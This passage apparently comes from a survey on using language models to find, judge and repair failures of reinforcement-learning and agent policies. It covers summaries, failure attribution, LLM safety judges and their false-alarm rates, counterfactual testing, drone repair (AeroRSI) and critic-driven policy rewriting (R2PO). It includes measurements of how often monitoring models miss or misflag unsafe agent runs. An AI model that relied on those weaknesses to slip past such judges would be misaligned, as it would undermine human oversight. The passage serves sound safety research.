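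A language model can also summarise a whole policy. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) trained agents to open doors, avoid lava and dodge moving obstacles on small grids. A program turned 50 runs of each agent into plain sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised them. Six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of GPT-4 Turbo's points. Both figures count partial matches as half. For example, nobody accepted the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls.

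Admoni and colleagues then compared the summaries with video highlights in a study of 192 people. About three quarters preferred the text, but it didn't make them significantly better at picking out the described agent from three videos. One participant praised a summary for explaining why the agent turned at odd corners. Another thought the text had revealed code that the agent was using, although GPT-4 Turbo had seen only a record of what the agent observed and did.

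These summaries are also likely to miss rare violations. If a policy causes a violation in one run out of 100, a sample of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing none.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

*Failure attribution* means finding the step that made a run fail. Most recent measurements of it concern agents built from language models, which search the web, run programs and pass messages to each other. These agents are not reinforcement-learning policies for control tasks, and their failures are wrong answers or unfinished jobs, not safety violations. But the problem is much the same, since one early mistake may ruin a run many steps later.

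Researchers define the step at fault in different ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the earliest critical error that causes the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one component invents a fact and a second component meant to check facts lets it through, they blame the second. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several steps to be at fault, and doesn't require that correcting any one of them would have prevented the failure. This is a problem for repair, because a language model might correctly name a faulty step whose correction wouldn't prevent the failure.

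The first dedicated test was Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), with 184 failed runs by agents based on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues later argued that its records leave out too much, because they contain what each component wrote but not what it received. In at least 21% of cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the fault from these records. Chen and colleagues built a new test from 220 failed runs with complete records. The table gives the accuracy of a language model that could search the record before answering.

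| What the language model could use | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record, plus re-running from suspected steps | 67% | 33% |

In these tests the language model was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy in identifying the step fell to 26% with the complete record and 28% with re-running. An engineer relying on even the best of these results would look at the wrong step two times out of three.

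The human labels are uncertain too. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on the step before they discussed their disagreements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the language model's "wrong" answers may therefore be defensible.

The two tests also gave opposite results on how to present a long record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports that language models find the step better when they read the log bit by bit, because they struggle to locate details in a long text. In Chen and colleagues' test, accuracy on the step was 28% when models read everything at once and 17% when they read it bit by bit. Newer models may handle long texts better, but the more complete records could also explain the difference.

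Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. But in October 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* still described language-model judges as expensive and sometimes unreliable on long runs. One alternative is to train a program only on successful runs and use it to look for departures from them. The October paper objects that such a program learns only what successful runs look like, and that its examples may become outdated as agents and tasks change.

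### Judging whether a run was unsafe

In other tests, a language model judges whether a run was unsafe. An early example is R-Judge (2024). According to *AgentAuditor* (2025), it contains 569 records of language-model agents at work, 52.7% of them unsafe. The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,000 simulated runs averaging nine turns, in which a danger planted early may take effect only several turns later. About half the runs are unsafe. GPT-5.4 judged 73.7% of all the runs correctly. It caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its reported scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate overall, catching 71% of the unsafe runs and flagging about 18% of the safe ones.

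Diagnosis was much harder than detection. For each unsafe run, the language model had to pick the source of the danger from eight categories and the type of misbehaviour from 14. GPT-5.4 got the source right in 33.6% of cases and the type of misbehaviour in 13.5%, compared with about 12% and 7% for random guessing. A specialised model with only four billion parameters identified the source in 46.8% of cases, but was worse than GPT-5.4 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

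Some of these errors may reflect unclear categories. Five people who reviewed the whole dataset changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels but corrected the finer labels on 129 of the unsafe runs. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better. Still, a model that correctly judges a run unsafe can misdiagnose it.

### Diagnosing robot failures from video

Vision-language models show a similar gap between detecting a failure and locating it. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, collected 5,202 recordings of a two-armed robot and tested 16 existing models on 500 of them. The models had to identify whether the task failed, which video frame showed the failure approaching, and which part of the task it began in. The researchers also trained their own model on the remaining recordings.

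| Model | Noticed whether the task failed | Chose the right frame | Chose the right part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 47% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 48% | 33% |
| Zeng and colleagues' own model | 98% | 93% | 93% |

The 93% score for noticing failures is less impressive than it looks, because about 87% of all the recordings show failures. If the test has the same mix, a model that always answered "failed" would score about 87%.

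Zeng and colleagues' own model has only eight billion parameters, so a lack of size doesn't explain the low scores for location. But their model had an advantage, because its training recordings came from the same robot as the test, and at least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appeared in training. The researchers also used the model to supervise a robot on three new tasks, and its corrections raised the success rate from about half to about three quarters. This experiment measured task success, not safety, and the robot's policy had learned by imitation. People steered the robot by remote control in most of the original recordings, so the failures may differ from those of a trained policy.

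In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) studied robots that do something sensible but not what they were told, such as lifting the blue block instead of the red one. The researchers created these failures by pairing recordings of successful runs with the wrong instruction. With a single camera view, GPT-4o was right 58% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL was right 68% of the time.

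In the published scores, GPT-4o caught about 94% of the failures but also rejected about three quarters of the successful runs. Qwen2.5-VL accepted 92% of the successful runs but caught only about 41% of the failures. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which matters a great deal when choosing a critic for a dangerous machine.

A three-billion-parameter model that Grislain and colleagues trained for the task reached 91% in simulation. On recordings of real robots it scored 56% with one camera view, and further training on real recordings with two views raised this to 74%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 75% on the same recordings without any special training, so the specialised model's advantage in simulation didn't carry over to real robots.

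### Why most alarms can be false

A judge's accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to its performance when violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps are unsafe, and that a language model classifies both safe and unsafe steps correctly 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are unsafe. The model flags 90 of these, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe steps. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged steps, or about 8%, are unsafe.

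In general, let $p$ be the share of cases that are unsafe, $r$ the share of unsafe cases that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of safe cases that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists six sets of agent runs that researchers use to test safety judges. Unsafe runs make up about half of R-Judge and ATBench. The set with the lowest share, about 18%, contains runs where the agents faced planted malicious instructions. The next table shows how many alarms would be true at these rates and at 1%. The last column uses GPT-5.4's scores on ATBench and assumes they stay the same as violations become rarer.

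| Share of cases that are unsafe | True alarms, judge 90% right on both kinds | True alarms, GPT-5.4's rates on ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 18% | 66% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |

If 1% of cases are unsafe and a judge catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 0.9% of safe cases if half its alarms are to be true. Adding a second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each judge is right 90% of the time, 45% of the cases that both flag would be unsafe. Two copies of the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

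It's better to use an ordinary program than a language model when the program can do the job. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks for violations that show up directly in a command or in the state of the environment, and a language model only for cases that need interpretation. For many reinforcement-learning policies, fixed checks would catch a large share of violations, since a program can easily tell that a battery is empty or a car has exceeded a speed limit.

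The language model would then need to read only the runs that ended in a violation, where faulty steps are much more common. If one step in a 20-step run was at fault, and the model judged both faulty and sound steps correctly 90% of the time, 32% of the steps it flagged would be faulty, instead of 8%. But an engineer who changed the policy at every flagged step would still mostly be changing sound actions.

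## Working out what would have happened after a different action

Once a language model has identified a step as the cause of a failed run, an engineer needs to know whether a different action at that step would have prevented the failure. The record of the run contains only what the policy did, so it can't show this. With a simulator, the engineer can go back to that state, try the other action and see what happens.

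### One different action or a different policy

People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a car changed lanes instead of slowing down. These contrastive questions have the form "Why p rather than q?", where p is what happened and q is what the person expected. For a reinforcement-learning agent, q can be one different action, after which the agent behaves as usual, or a different policy for the whole run.

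*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes a program that shows what would have happened if a car on a simulated highway had taken one different action. In each state, the program saves the state, makes the car take the policy's second-ranked action, and records the next seven steps with the policy back in control. It then reloads the saved state and continues with the policy's first choice. Viewers see both outcomes in one video.

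In one study, 115 people judged which of two behaviours, such as driving fast or changing lanes, a policy's reward favoured more. Those who saw only videos of what would have happened after a different action got 42% of the answers right. Those who saw only bar charts of the expected reward from each behaviour got 45% right, and those who saw both got 64%. A second study had similar results, so the videos alone were not enough to show people which behaviour the reward favoured.

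A single different action often changes very little, because the policy can undo it at the next step. When Amitai and colleagues picked the states where the policy's estimates for its actions differed most, the cars returned to their original path so quickly that the actual and alternative futures looked almost identical. An override that changes the action in one state fails for the same reason if the old policy then returns to the unsafe path.

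One approach is to change a whole sequence of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for sequences that earn more reward than the recorded one while staying close to it, for example by slightly altering a diabetic patient's insulin doses. The search can keep some decisions fixed, such as the dose a doctor prescribes when blood sugar is low. The method found a better sequence in more than 50–80% of test cases, according to AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025).

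Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, change the policy throughout. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen average return. If $J_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the original policy, the method minimises

$$|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi).$$

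The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $k$ sets the weight of this term.

The target return can be higher or lower than the policy's current return. One policy for landing a simulated spacecraft averaged a return of 50 and tended to drop suddenly halfway down and land near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, COUNTERPOL produced a policy that descended evenly and landed between the flags. With a target of 0, the new policy fell freely and landed outside the flags. An engineer can compare the three policies to see which behaviors lowered the original policy's return.

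If the target is the highest return possible, $J_\pi$ can never exceed it, so closing the gap is the same as maximising $J_\pi$. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that finding the "explanation" with their method is then equivalent to retraining the policy with trust-region training, a standard approach that limits how far each update can move the policy.

To reach distant targets, Deshmukh and colleagues regularly replace $\pi_0$ in the formula with the latest version of the policy, so each version only has to stay close to the one before. The final policy may still be far from the original. A CartPole policy with a return of 236 needed an average of 10 replacements to reach a return of 250, and 303 to reach 450.

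COUNTERPOL also targets return rather than safety. Making its target a zero probability of violation, which Deshmukh and colleagues didn't try, would make it similar to Zhou and colleagues' search for the safe policy that deviates least from the original.

### Turning a question into a simulation

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask about either kind of change in ordinary language. In its test problem, two pumps send water through four connected tanks, and a reinforcement-learning policy has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. Five language-model agents, all using GPT-4.1 by default, share the work of answering.

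A *coordinator* decides what kind of question the user has asked. If the user wants to know what would happen with pump 1 at 2.5 volts for a few minutes, an ordinary program substitutes that voltage. If the user asks for "more conservative" control, the coordinator picks a smoothing factor $\alpha$, and the program computes each new action as

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}),$$

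where $a_t$ is the original action. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the voltage moves only 30% of the way from its last value towards the original one.

To test a new control rule, a *coder* writes a program and the simulator runs it. An *evaluator* checks whether the resulting trajectory fits the request. If the program crashes or does the wrong thing, a *debugger* advises the coder, which gets up to ten attempts. Finally, an *explainer* describes the outcome. In one example, a user asked about replacing the policy for 200 seconds with a controller that switches each pump between 1 and 8 volts. The simulation showed one lower tank falling sharply below its set level and the other overshooting.

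In this arrangement, GPT-4.1 only translates the question and describes the simulator's answer. It doesn't have to predict the effect of an action, which avoids a weakness that Lu and colleagues measured. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 identified the right kind of question 97.5% of the time when its prompt included examples and 96.6% of the time without them. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without them.

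Writing new policies was harder. Kim and colleagues ran each of ten requests seven times and counted a run as a failure if the coder produced no acceptable program in ten attempts. Some programs ran without errors but omitted part of the request, such as turning a pump to its maximum when a tank was low. The debugger significantly reduced the number of failures and attempts. Without it, the coder often repeated the same programming error until it ran out of attempts.

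The evaluator is a language model, so the failure count would miss any wrong program it approved. The system also handles only simple if-then rules, and the user has to come up with the alternative. Kim and colleagues tested whether the system could answer questions about a policy, but not whether the answers helped anyone make a policy safer.

### The value of an action under the current policy

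When the TalkToAgent experiments end a substitution, the original policy takes over again. A proposed repair to a single action needs the same treatment. Its value is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right],$$

where $G$ is the discounted return.

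The $\pi$ matters because the same action can have a different value under a different policy. Suppose a drone is heading for a building and can either turn into a narrow alley or climb over the roof. A skilled pilot would succeed 95% of the time in the alley and 90% of the time over the roof. The trained policy handles tight spaces badly, so it would succeed 30% of the time in the alley and 80% over the roof. The alley is therefore the better choice only for the pilot, unless someone also teaches the policy how to fly through it.

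A language model that reads a failed run is likely to suggest what a competent agent would do, which may well be to take the alley. The record doesn't show whether the policy could continue from there.

For safety, the corresponding quantity is the probability of ever reaching a violation after taking $a$ and then following $\pi$. When the states are few enough to list, the equations that Storm solves give this probability exactly. If no override has a higher violation probability than the action it replaces, a standard result about policy improvement guarantees that using all the overrides together can't make the policy less safe. Retraining a neural network doesn't have this guarantee, since it can change actions in other states too.

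When there are too many states to list, the value of an action has to be estimated from trial runs. An engineer restores the simulator to the saved state, takes the proposed action, and lets the policy continue from there. The engineer repeats this several times and averages the outcomes.

### AeroRSI: keeping the repairs the policy can carry on from

*AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete repair method on this idea, without using a language model as a critic. Its policy flies a simulated drone to a target described in words, using two cameras and a rough direction. The policy is a vision-language-action model with two billion parameters that learned by imitating expert flights, not by reinforcement learning.

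In each round, the policy first flies 7,611 training routes. A flight fails if the drone crashes, gets stuck, flies the wrong way, lands too early or runs out of time. The cause may occur well before the failure, so a program saves the states 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions before each one. It then draws 2,400 of these states at random as *anchors*, the places to look for a repair. Gross and Spieker's procedure goes back only one step.

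At each anchor, the program assembles up to eight candidate actions: the original action, up to four others sampled from the policy, and three from simple rules. The *potential field* rule pulls the drone towards the target and pushes it away from obstacles. The second rule does much the same but keeps the original forward motion, and the third makes the drone climb.

The simulator returns to the anchor for every candidate, takes that action and lets the policy fly on for 8 to 20 actions, always past the point where the original flight failed. The candidate's score is

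$$S = \Delta d - 100\,[\text{failure}] + 20\,[\text{success}],$$

where $\Delta d$ is the progress towards the target in metres, and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A crash therefore cancels out 100 metres of progress. To qualify, a candidate must either land successfully or get through the whole test without failing and at least 4 metres closer to the target.

Chance affects each flight, so the program also runs two repeat tests. It first repeats the flight with the original action. If the drone doesn't fail this time, the program drops the anchor unless the best candidate beats the original by at least 4 points. It then tests the two best candidates in a second flight each and accepts the first that qualifies again. In the first round, 44% of anchors produced a repair.

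The policy then trains on the accepted actions. A fifth of the training weight goes to states from successful flights, where the target is the current policy's own action. This helps preserve the policy's behaviour elsewhere. After the first round, the drone crashed in 29.5% of test flights with these states included and 32.0% without them, when it also turned more often. From the second round on, the training also repeats some of the previous round's repairs.

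Wu and colleagues tested each version of the policy on 3,005 routes that it had not trained on:

| | Original policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 46.4% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| Crashed | 38.6% | 29.5% | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Ran out of time | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Reached the target on unfamiliar maps | 36.9% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 46.2% |

Collisions fell by half, but the drone still crashed in almost one flight in five. The third round's gain in success rate is no larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same policy, which is about two points. The success rate rose by 27 points on familiar maps but only 9 on unfamiliar ones, so much of the improvement depends on having practised on the same maps.

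The repairs also raised the drone's typical peak height, which the score doesn't measure, from 10 to 36 metres, because many of them climb over obstacles. When the researchers capped the height at 15 metres above the start, the policy kept about four fifths of its gain. Anyone with a height limit would have to add it to the score, or the repairs could violate it.

### How much the continuations matter

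Wu and colleagues repeated the first round with different ways of choosing the training actions. In the "untested" version, they trained the policy on the proposed action at every anchor without first checking where that action led.

| Training actions | Reached the target | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| Potential field, untested | 39.8% | about 25% |
| A random choice of the three rules, untested | 49.2% | about 25% |
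| The three rules, tested by continuation | 61.6% | about 25% |
| Rules and sampled actions, judged after two actions | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Rules and sampled actions, tested by continuation | 57.6% | 29.5% |

With the potential field, the drone crashed less often but also succeeded less often, because it got stuck or flew away from the target. Testing the three rules raised success by 12.4 points but hardly changed the number of crashes, so an engineer who counted only crashes would have missed the improvement.

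Judging candidates after only two actions led to 4.2 points more collisions than running the full test. In one case, a sharp turn left the drone 6 metres behind the candidates that flew straight at the target. Those candidates then hit a palm tree, and only the turn led to a completed flight. At nearly a quarter of the anchors with a repair, the candidate closest to the target after two actions went on to fail or stall.

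The repeat tests mattered much less. Without them, success after the first round was no worse, at 58.4%. Accepted repairs didn't always work. When the original policy flew them once more, 81% qualified, and when it flew on to the end of the route, 57% reached the target. This is a large improvement, since all these flights had originally failed, but some would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

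The experiments also show that an action's value changes with the policy. At the anchors repaired in the first round, the action that had led to failure qualified only 27% of the time when the original policy flew it again, compared with 57% under the first-round policy and 67% under the third-round policy. The accepted repairs still worked at 87–89% of these anchors under the later policies. New rounds are therefore useful mainly because later policies fail in different places. On routes where both the original policy and its first successor failed, the two failures were typically 40 metres apart.

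### Suggestions from a language model are candidates

Like a language model's suggestions, the three flying rules come from outside the policy and are sensible but unreliable. At the anchors where the original failure happened again, each rule's action qualified only 48–61% of the time in the first round. For actions sampled from the policy itself, testing raised success by only 1.0 point, and Wu and colleagues conclude that testing helps more the more a proposal differs from what the policy already does. A language model's suggestion may differ a lot. Nobody has run this experiment with a language model in place of the rules, but the results are a strong reason to test each of its suggestions before training on it.

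Testing also makes it safer to use an unreliable language model, since a bad suggestion wastes some simulator time but doesn't reach the policy. The cleaning robot had only nine actions, so all of them could be tried, but the drone has nearly a million, so a model's suggestions may be useful. At 13% of the anchors with a repeatable failure, neither the rules nor the sampled actions provided a repair, and a language model might find one.

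*COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests alternatives to failed actions by running them, for agents that write code, database queries and proofs. When an action fails, a language model or a fixed rule proposes up to four edited versions of it, and a test suite or proof checker checks each one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar test to a robot arm. GPT-6.1 Sol takes over the simulated arm shortly before or after a mistake and corrects it, for example by picking up an object that the policy failed to grasp. The policy then continues from there. If it drops the object, the simulator goes back to the moment of the handover, and GPT-6.1 Sol demonstrates more of the task before the policy tries again. This deals with the problem of the pilot and the alley by extending the demonstration until the policy can finish the task.

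After training on 27 of these corrections along with its original data, the policy completed 88 of 100 test tasks. With the same amount of extra training on the original data alone, it completed 78. The corrections turned 18 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0755). Zhang trained each version only once, measured task success rather than safety, and started from a policy that had learned by imitation. Zhang also didn't compare corrections with and without the handover test, so the experiment doesn't show how much the test contributed.

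### When the saved state can't be restored

Returning to a saved state takes some care even in simulation. Wu and colleagues paused the simulator while saving and restoring, and discarded any anchor where the policy no longer chose its original action. Zhang's system reconstructs a state by replaying every action up to it, and stops if the result doesn't match. If a physical robot knocked over a glass, someone would have to rebuild the scene, and details such as exactly how the robot was gripping the glass would be lost.

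An engineer who cannot restore states has to rely on records of past runs, which contain no direct evidence about actions the policy never took in similar circumstances. This is a serious gap when the policy always takes the same action in a given state, because the proposed repair is then an action it has never taken there.

Even when the records include both actions, they can't show how a particular run would have gone with the other action. Suppose a robot can move boxes by pushing or lifting, and each method fails half the time. Both methods might fail on slippery boxes and work on rough ones, so switching would never help. Or pushing might fail on slippery boxes and lifting on rough ones, so switching would turn every failure into a success and every success into a failure. If nobody recorded which boxes were slippery, the records would look the same in both cases.

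In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, records determine the average effect of switching actions but not the effect in an individual case. The average is enough to estimate $Q^\pi$ if the records cover both actions well, but not to tell whether a given failure was avoidable. An engineer could therefore mistake bad luck for a flaw in the policy and change a sound decision.

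Comparing two actions from the same restored state also takes far fewer runs than comparing them in separate situations, especially if the simulator can replay the same random events so that both actions face the same friction, weights and disturbances. If their outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the comparison needs $1-\rho$ times as many runs. With a correlation of 0.9, that is a tenth as many.

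Yang and colleagues propose learning a model of the robot's surroundings instead. The model would infer hidden properties such as weight and friction from what happened, then use the same values to predict the result of each alternative action. The paper gives the theory and a plan for experiments but no results. It also proves that a good fit to the records doesn't show that such predictions are right for an individual run, so the model would need checking against a simulator that can restore states.

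*Imagining Recovery* (2026) measures how closely imagined continuations match real ones. Across six combinations of robot policy and test, the median error ranged from 0.36 to 3.28 centimetres, within the safety margins the method uses before the robot touches anything. The largest errors came from GR00T, in cases where even two real replays ended up 11 to 41 centimetres apart. In such cases, a single continuation, real or imagined, is weak evidence of whether an action is a good repair, and a reliable estimate requires repeated runs.

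## Letting a language model edit a small policy directly

After an action passes a test in the simulator, the policy still has to be updated to choose it. Wu and colleagues did this by training their drone's network on the accepted actions. If a policy is short enough to fit in a prompt, a language model can write the new version directly, without that training.

### Policies short enough to write out

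The simplest such policy is a table that lists one action for every state. For the frozen lake that Gross used, the table has 16 entries, one for each square. A *linear policy* can handle continuous measurements such as speeds and angles. It gives each action $a$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the state's features $s_1,\dots,s_d$ plus a constant, and takes the action with the highest score:

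$$\text{score}(a) = w_{a,1}s_1 + \dots + w_{a,d}s_d + b_a.$$

CartPole has four features (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and two actions, so the whole policy is ten numbers. A policy can also be a short program of if-else rules, such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

Writing policies this way seems to work less well for tasks that need fine control. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026), a language model read a description of each task in Python code and proposed a new policy every round. It did well in many environments but fell short of standard reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robots.

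### Copying a network into a program

Most trained policies are networks too large to write out, but some can be copied into a smaller form. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that turns a trained network into a Python program. INTERPRETER records which action the network chooses in each state and fits a decision tree to these examples. It then runs the tree in the game and records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits another tree. After ten rounds, it keeps the best tree and writes it as if-else statements.

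Each test in the program compares one feature, or the difference between two features, with a threshold. For Atari games, the features are the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots but failed to control two others.

In the game *Seaquest*, the player is supposed to rescue divers with a submarine. But according to Kohler and colleagues, the game gives the agent points for killing enemies and none for bringing divers to the surface. The trained network ignored the divers, and so did the program copied from it. The researchers added two lines at the top of the program that send the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal position is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

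They also edited a program for Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the heights of the paddle and ball are 99.9% correlated, and the policy had learned to rely partly on the paddle. Such a policy can fail when the opponent stands still. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's height in the program prevented that failure and left normal play unchanged.

People made both edits by hand, and earlier research had already identified both faults, so the study didn't test whether a language model could diagnose or repair them. The edits also changed only the program copied from the network, so an engineer would have to use that program in place of the network. Even a two-line edit can have side effects. The new *Seaquest* rule comes before all the others, so the submarine can't shoot or dodge sideways while the rule applies.

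In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model reads a record of each run, traces failures to particular branches of a policy tree, and uses its findings to refine the branches in the next round. However, the original tree also comes from a language model rather than a trained policy network.

### One call to propose, another to revise

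*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* describes a method, R2PO for short, in which a language model writes tables and linear policies for ten small tasks. These include CartPole, the frozen lake and a simplified Pong. Each round has four steps:

1. In a first call, the language model reads the policies tried so far with their average rewards, and proposes a new one.
2. A simulator runs this policy 20 times and records the runs.
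3. In a second call, the language model acts as critic. It reads evidence from the 20 runs and writes a revised policy.
4. The simulator runs the revised policy 20 times, and the program keeps whichever version earned more on average.

The first call's prompt presents the task as finding the maximum of an unnamed mathematical function. Only the critic gets a description of the task. The critic also receives one complete run with the median return and a summary of all 20 runs: the average, lowest and highest reward, the run lengths, and the number of successes and failures. If the policy already scores above a set threshold, the prompt recommends changing nothing or making one very small edit.

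If $p_0$ is the proposed policy, $p_1$ the revised one and $\bar R$ the average reward over 20 runs, the rule for keeping the better version is

$$p_{\text{kept}} = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } \bar R(p_1) \ge \bar R(p_0),\\ p_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one example from the frozen lake, a policy reached the goal in 9 of 20 runs. The critic detected that the agent kept moving back and forth between two squares, and it changed the action for one of them. The new policy reached the goal in 14 of 20 runs. The critic's explanation was partly wrong, since it described a slip that would leave the agent on the same square, which can't happen there. But the new action is better because it removes the risk of slipping into the hole next to that square.

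Each repetition had 100 rounds, or 4,000 runs. On CartPole, R2PO averaged 475 out of a possible 500 over all rounds and found a policy with a perfect score in all ten repetitions. It had the highest average reward of all the methods on nine of the ten tasks. The language model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with only 20 billion parameters.

The comparison favours R2PO in some ways. Standard reinforcement learning got only 4,000 runs, which is very little for training a neural network. The prompts gave the language model the approximate best reward for each task, and most tasks are well-known public problems. R2PO starts from scratch, so its critic revised policies that the same language model had just proposed, rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

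### How much each part contributes

The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. The table gives the average reward over all rounds for three of the tasks.

| Version | CartPole (maximum 500) | Inverted pendulum (maximum 1,000) | Pong (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proposals per round, no critic | 338 | 466 | 0.86 |
| One call with a detailed prompt, no recorded runs | 418 | 127 | 2.06 |
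| Critic sees one typical run, every revision kept | 378 | 141 | 1.86 |
| Critic sees one typical run, better version kept | 416 | 380 | 2.20 |
| Critic sees best, worst and median runs, better version kept | 432 | 194 | 1.83 |
| Full method | 475 | 756 | 2.51 |

When the critic saw one typical run, selection (keeping the better version instead of every revision) gave a higher average reward on all ten tasks. Without selection, 34% of the revisions on CartPole and 32% on Pong were *regressions*, meaning they made the policy worse.

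Some of this difference is built in, since taking the better of two versions every round is bound to raise the average. But keeping every revision did at least as well as selection on six of the ten tasks when measured by the best policy found at any point. So selection mainly protects a good policy from a bad revision. This matters more in repair than in a search from scratch, because an engineer starts with a policy that already does most things well.

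The advice to leave good policies alone also helped. Without it, the average on CartPole fell from 475 to 438, and the results varied almost four times as much between repetitions.

### Salience bias

On CartPole, a critic that saw one typical run raised the reward by an average of 16.0 per revision, while a critic that saw the best, worst and median runs raised it by only 5.6. Seeing all three ought to help the critic distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* attributes the smaller gain to *salience bias*, the critic's tendency to focus on fixing the worst run in its prompt even when most runs went well.

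One CartPole policy kept the pole up for an average of 497.3 steps, and its worst run lasted 446. The critic diagnosed an overreaction in that run and changed five of the policy's ten numbers. The revised policy averaged 9.55 steps. In a similar case in Pong, the critic described a failure as rare and limited to one run, but still rewrote the whole policy to fix it. The average reward fell from 2.75 to 0.15.

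To measure how common this was, the researchers counted regressions in which the worst run did worse than the median run and the critic's reasoning mentioned the worst run. These made up 233 of 304 regressions (77%) on CartPole and 101 of 323 (31%) on Pong. The share was lower on Pong largely because the worst run was often no worse than the median one.

These counts don't show that attention to the worst run caused the regressions. Every prompt included the worst run, which did worse than the median in all 304 CartPole regressions. The 77% is therefore only the share of regressions in which the critic mentioned the worst run, and a critic that has to improve a policy will naturally discuss where that policy failed. The counts don't include how often the critic mentioned the worst run in the other 696 revisions. If it did so in about 533 of them, the share would also be 77%, and mentioning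 the worst run would have no connection with regression.

Comparing the versions doesn't settle the question either. Regressions were about as common when the critic received three runs (30.4%) as when it received one typical run (29.3%). The full method cut them to 13.7%, but it simultaneously removed the worst run and added both summary statistics and advice against changing good policies.

The Pong results give some support to the idea of salience bias. The average revision raised the reward by 0.62 when the worst run was no worse than the median, but lowered it by 0.35 when the median run was as good as the best and only the worst was poor. However, policies in the second group were already good, so an edit could raise their reward only a little but lower it a lot. A direct test would give the critic the same policy twice, once with the worst run and once with an ordinary run in its place,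 and compare the revisions.

### How a small edit ruined a good policy

In another round on CartPole, the full method started with a policy that averaged 436 steps and lasted the full 500 in 15 of 20 runs. The critic described the failures as sporadic and attributed them to pushes that were too strong. It changed only two of the ten numbers, one by 0.2 and the other by 0.3. The average fell to 173, so the program kept the original policy.

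This reasoning contains a basic mistake, although *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* presents it as careful, well-justified reasoning that still failed. The critic's explanation described the edit as narrowing the gap between the two actions' constants $b_a$. The edit raised one constant from −1.8 to −1.5 and left the other at −2, which widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.5.

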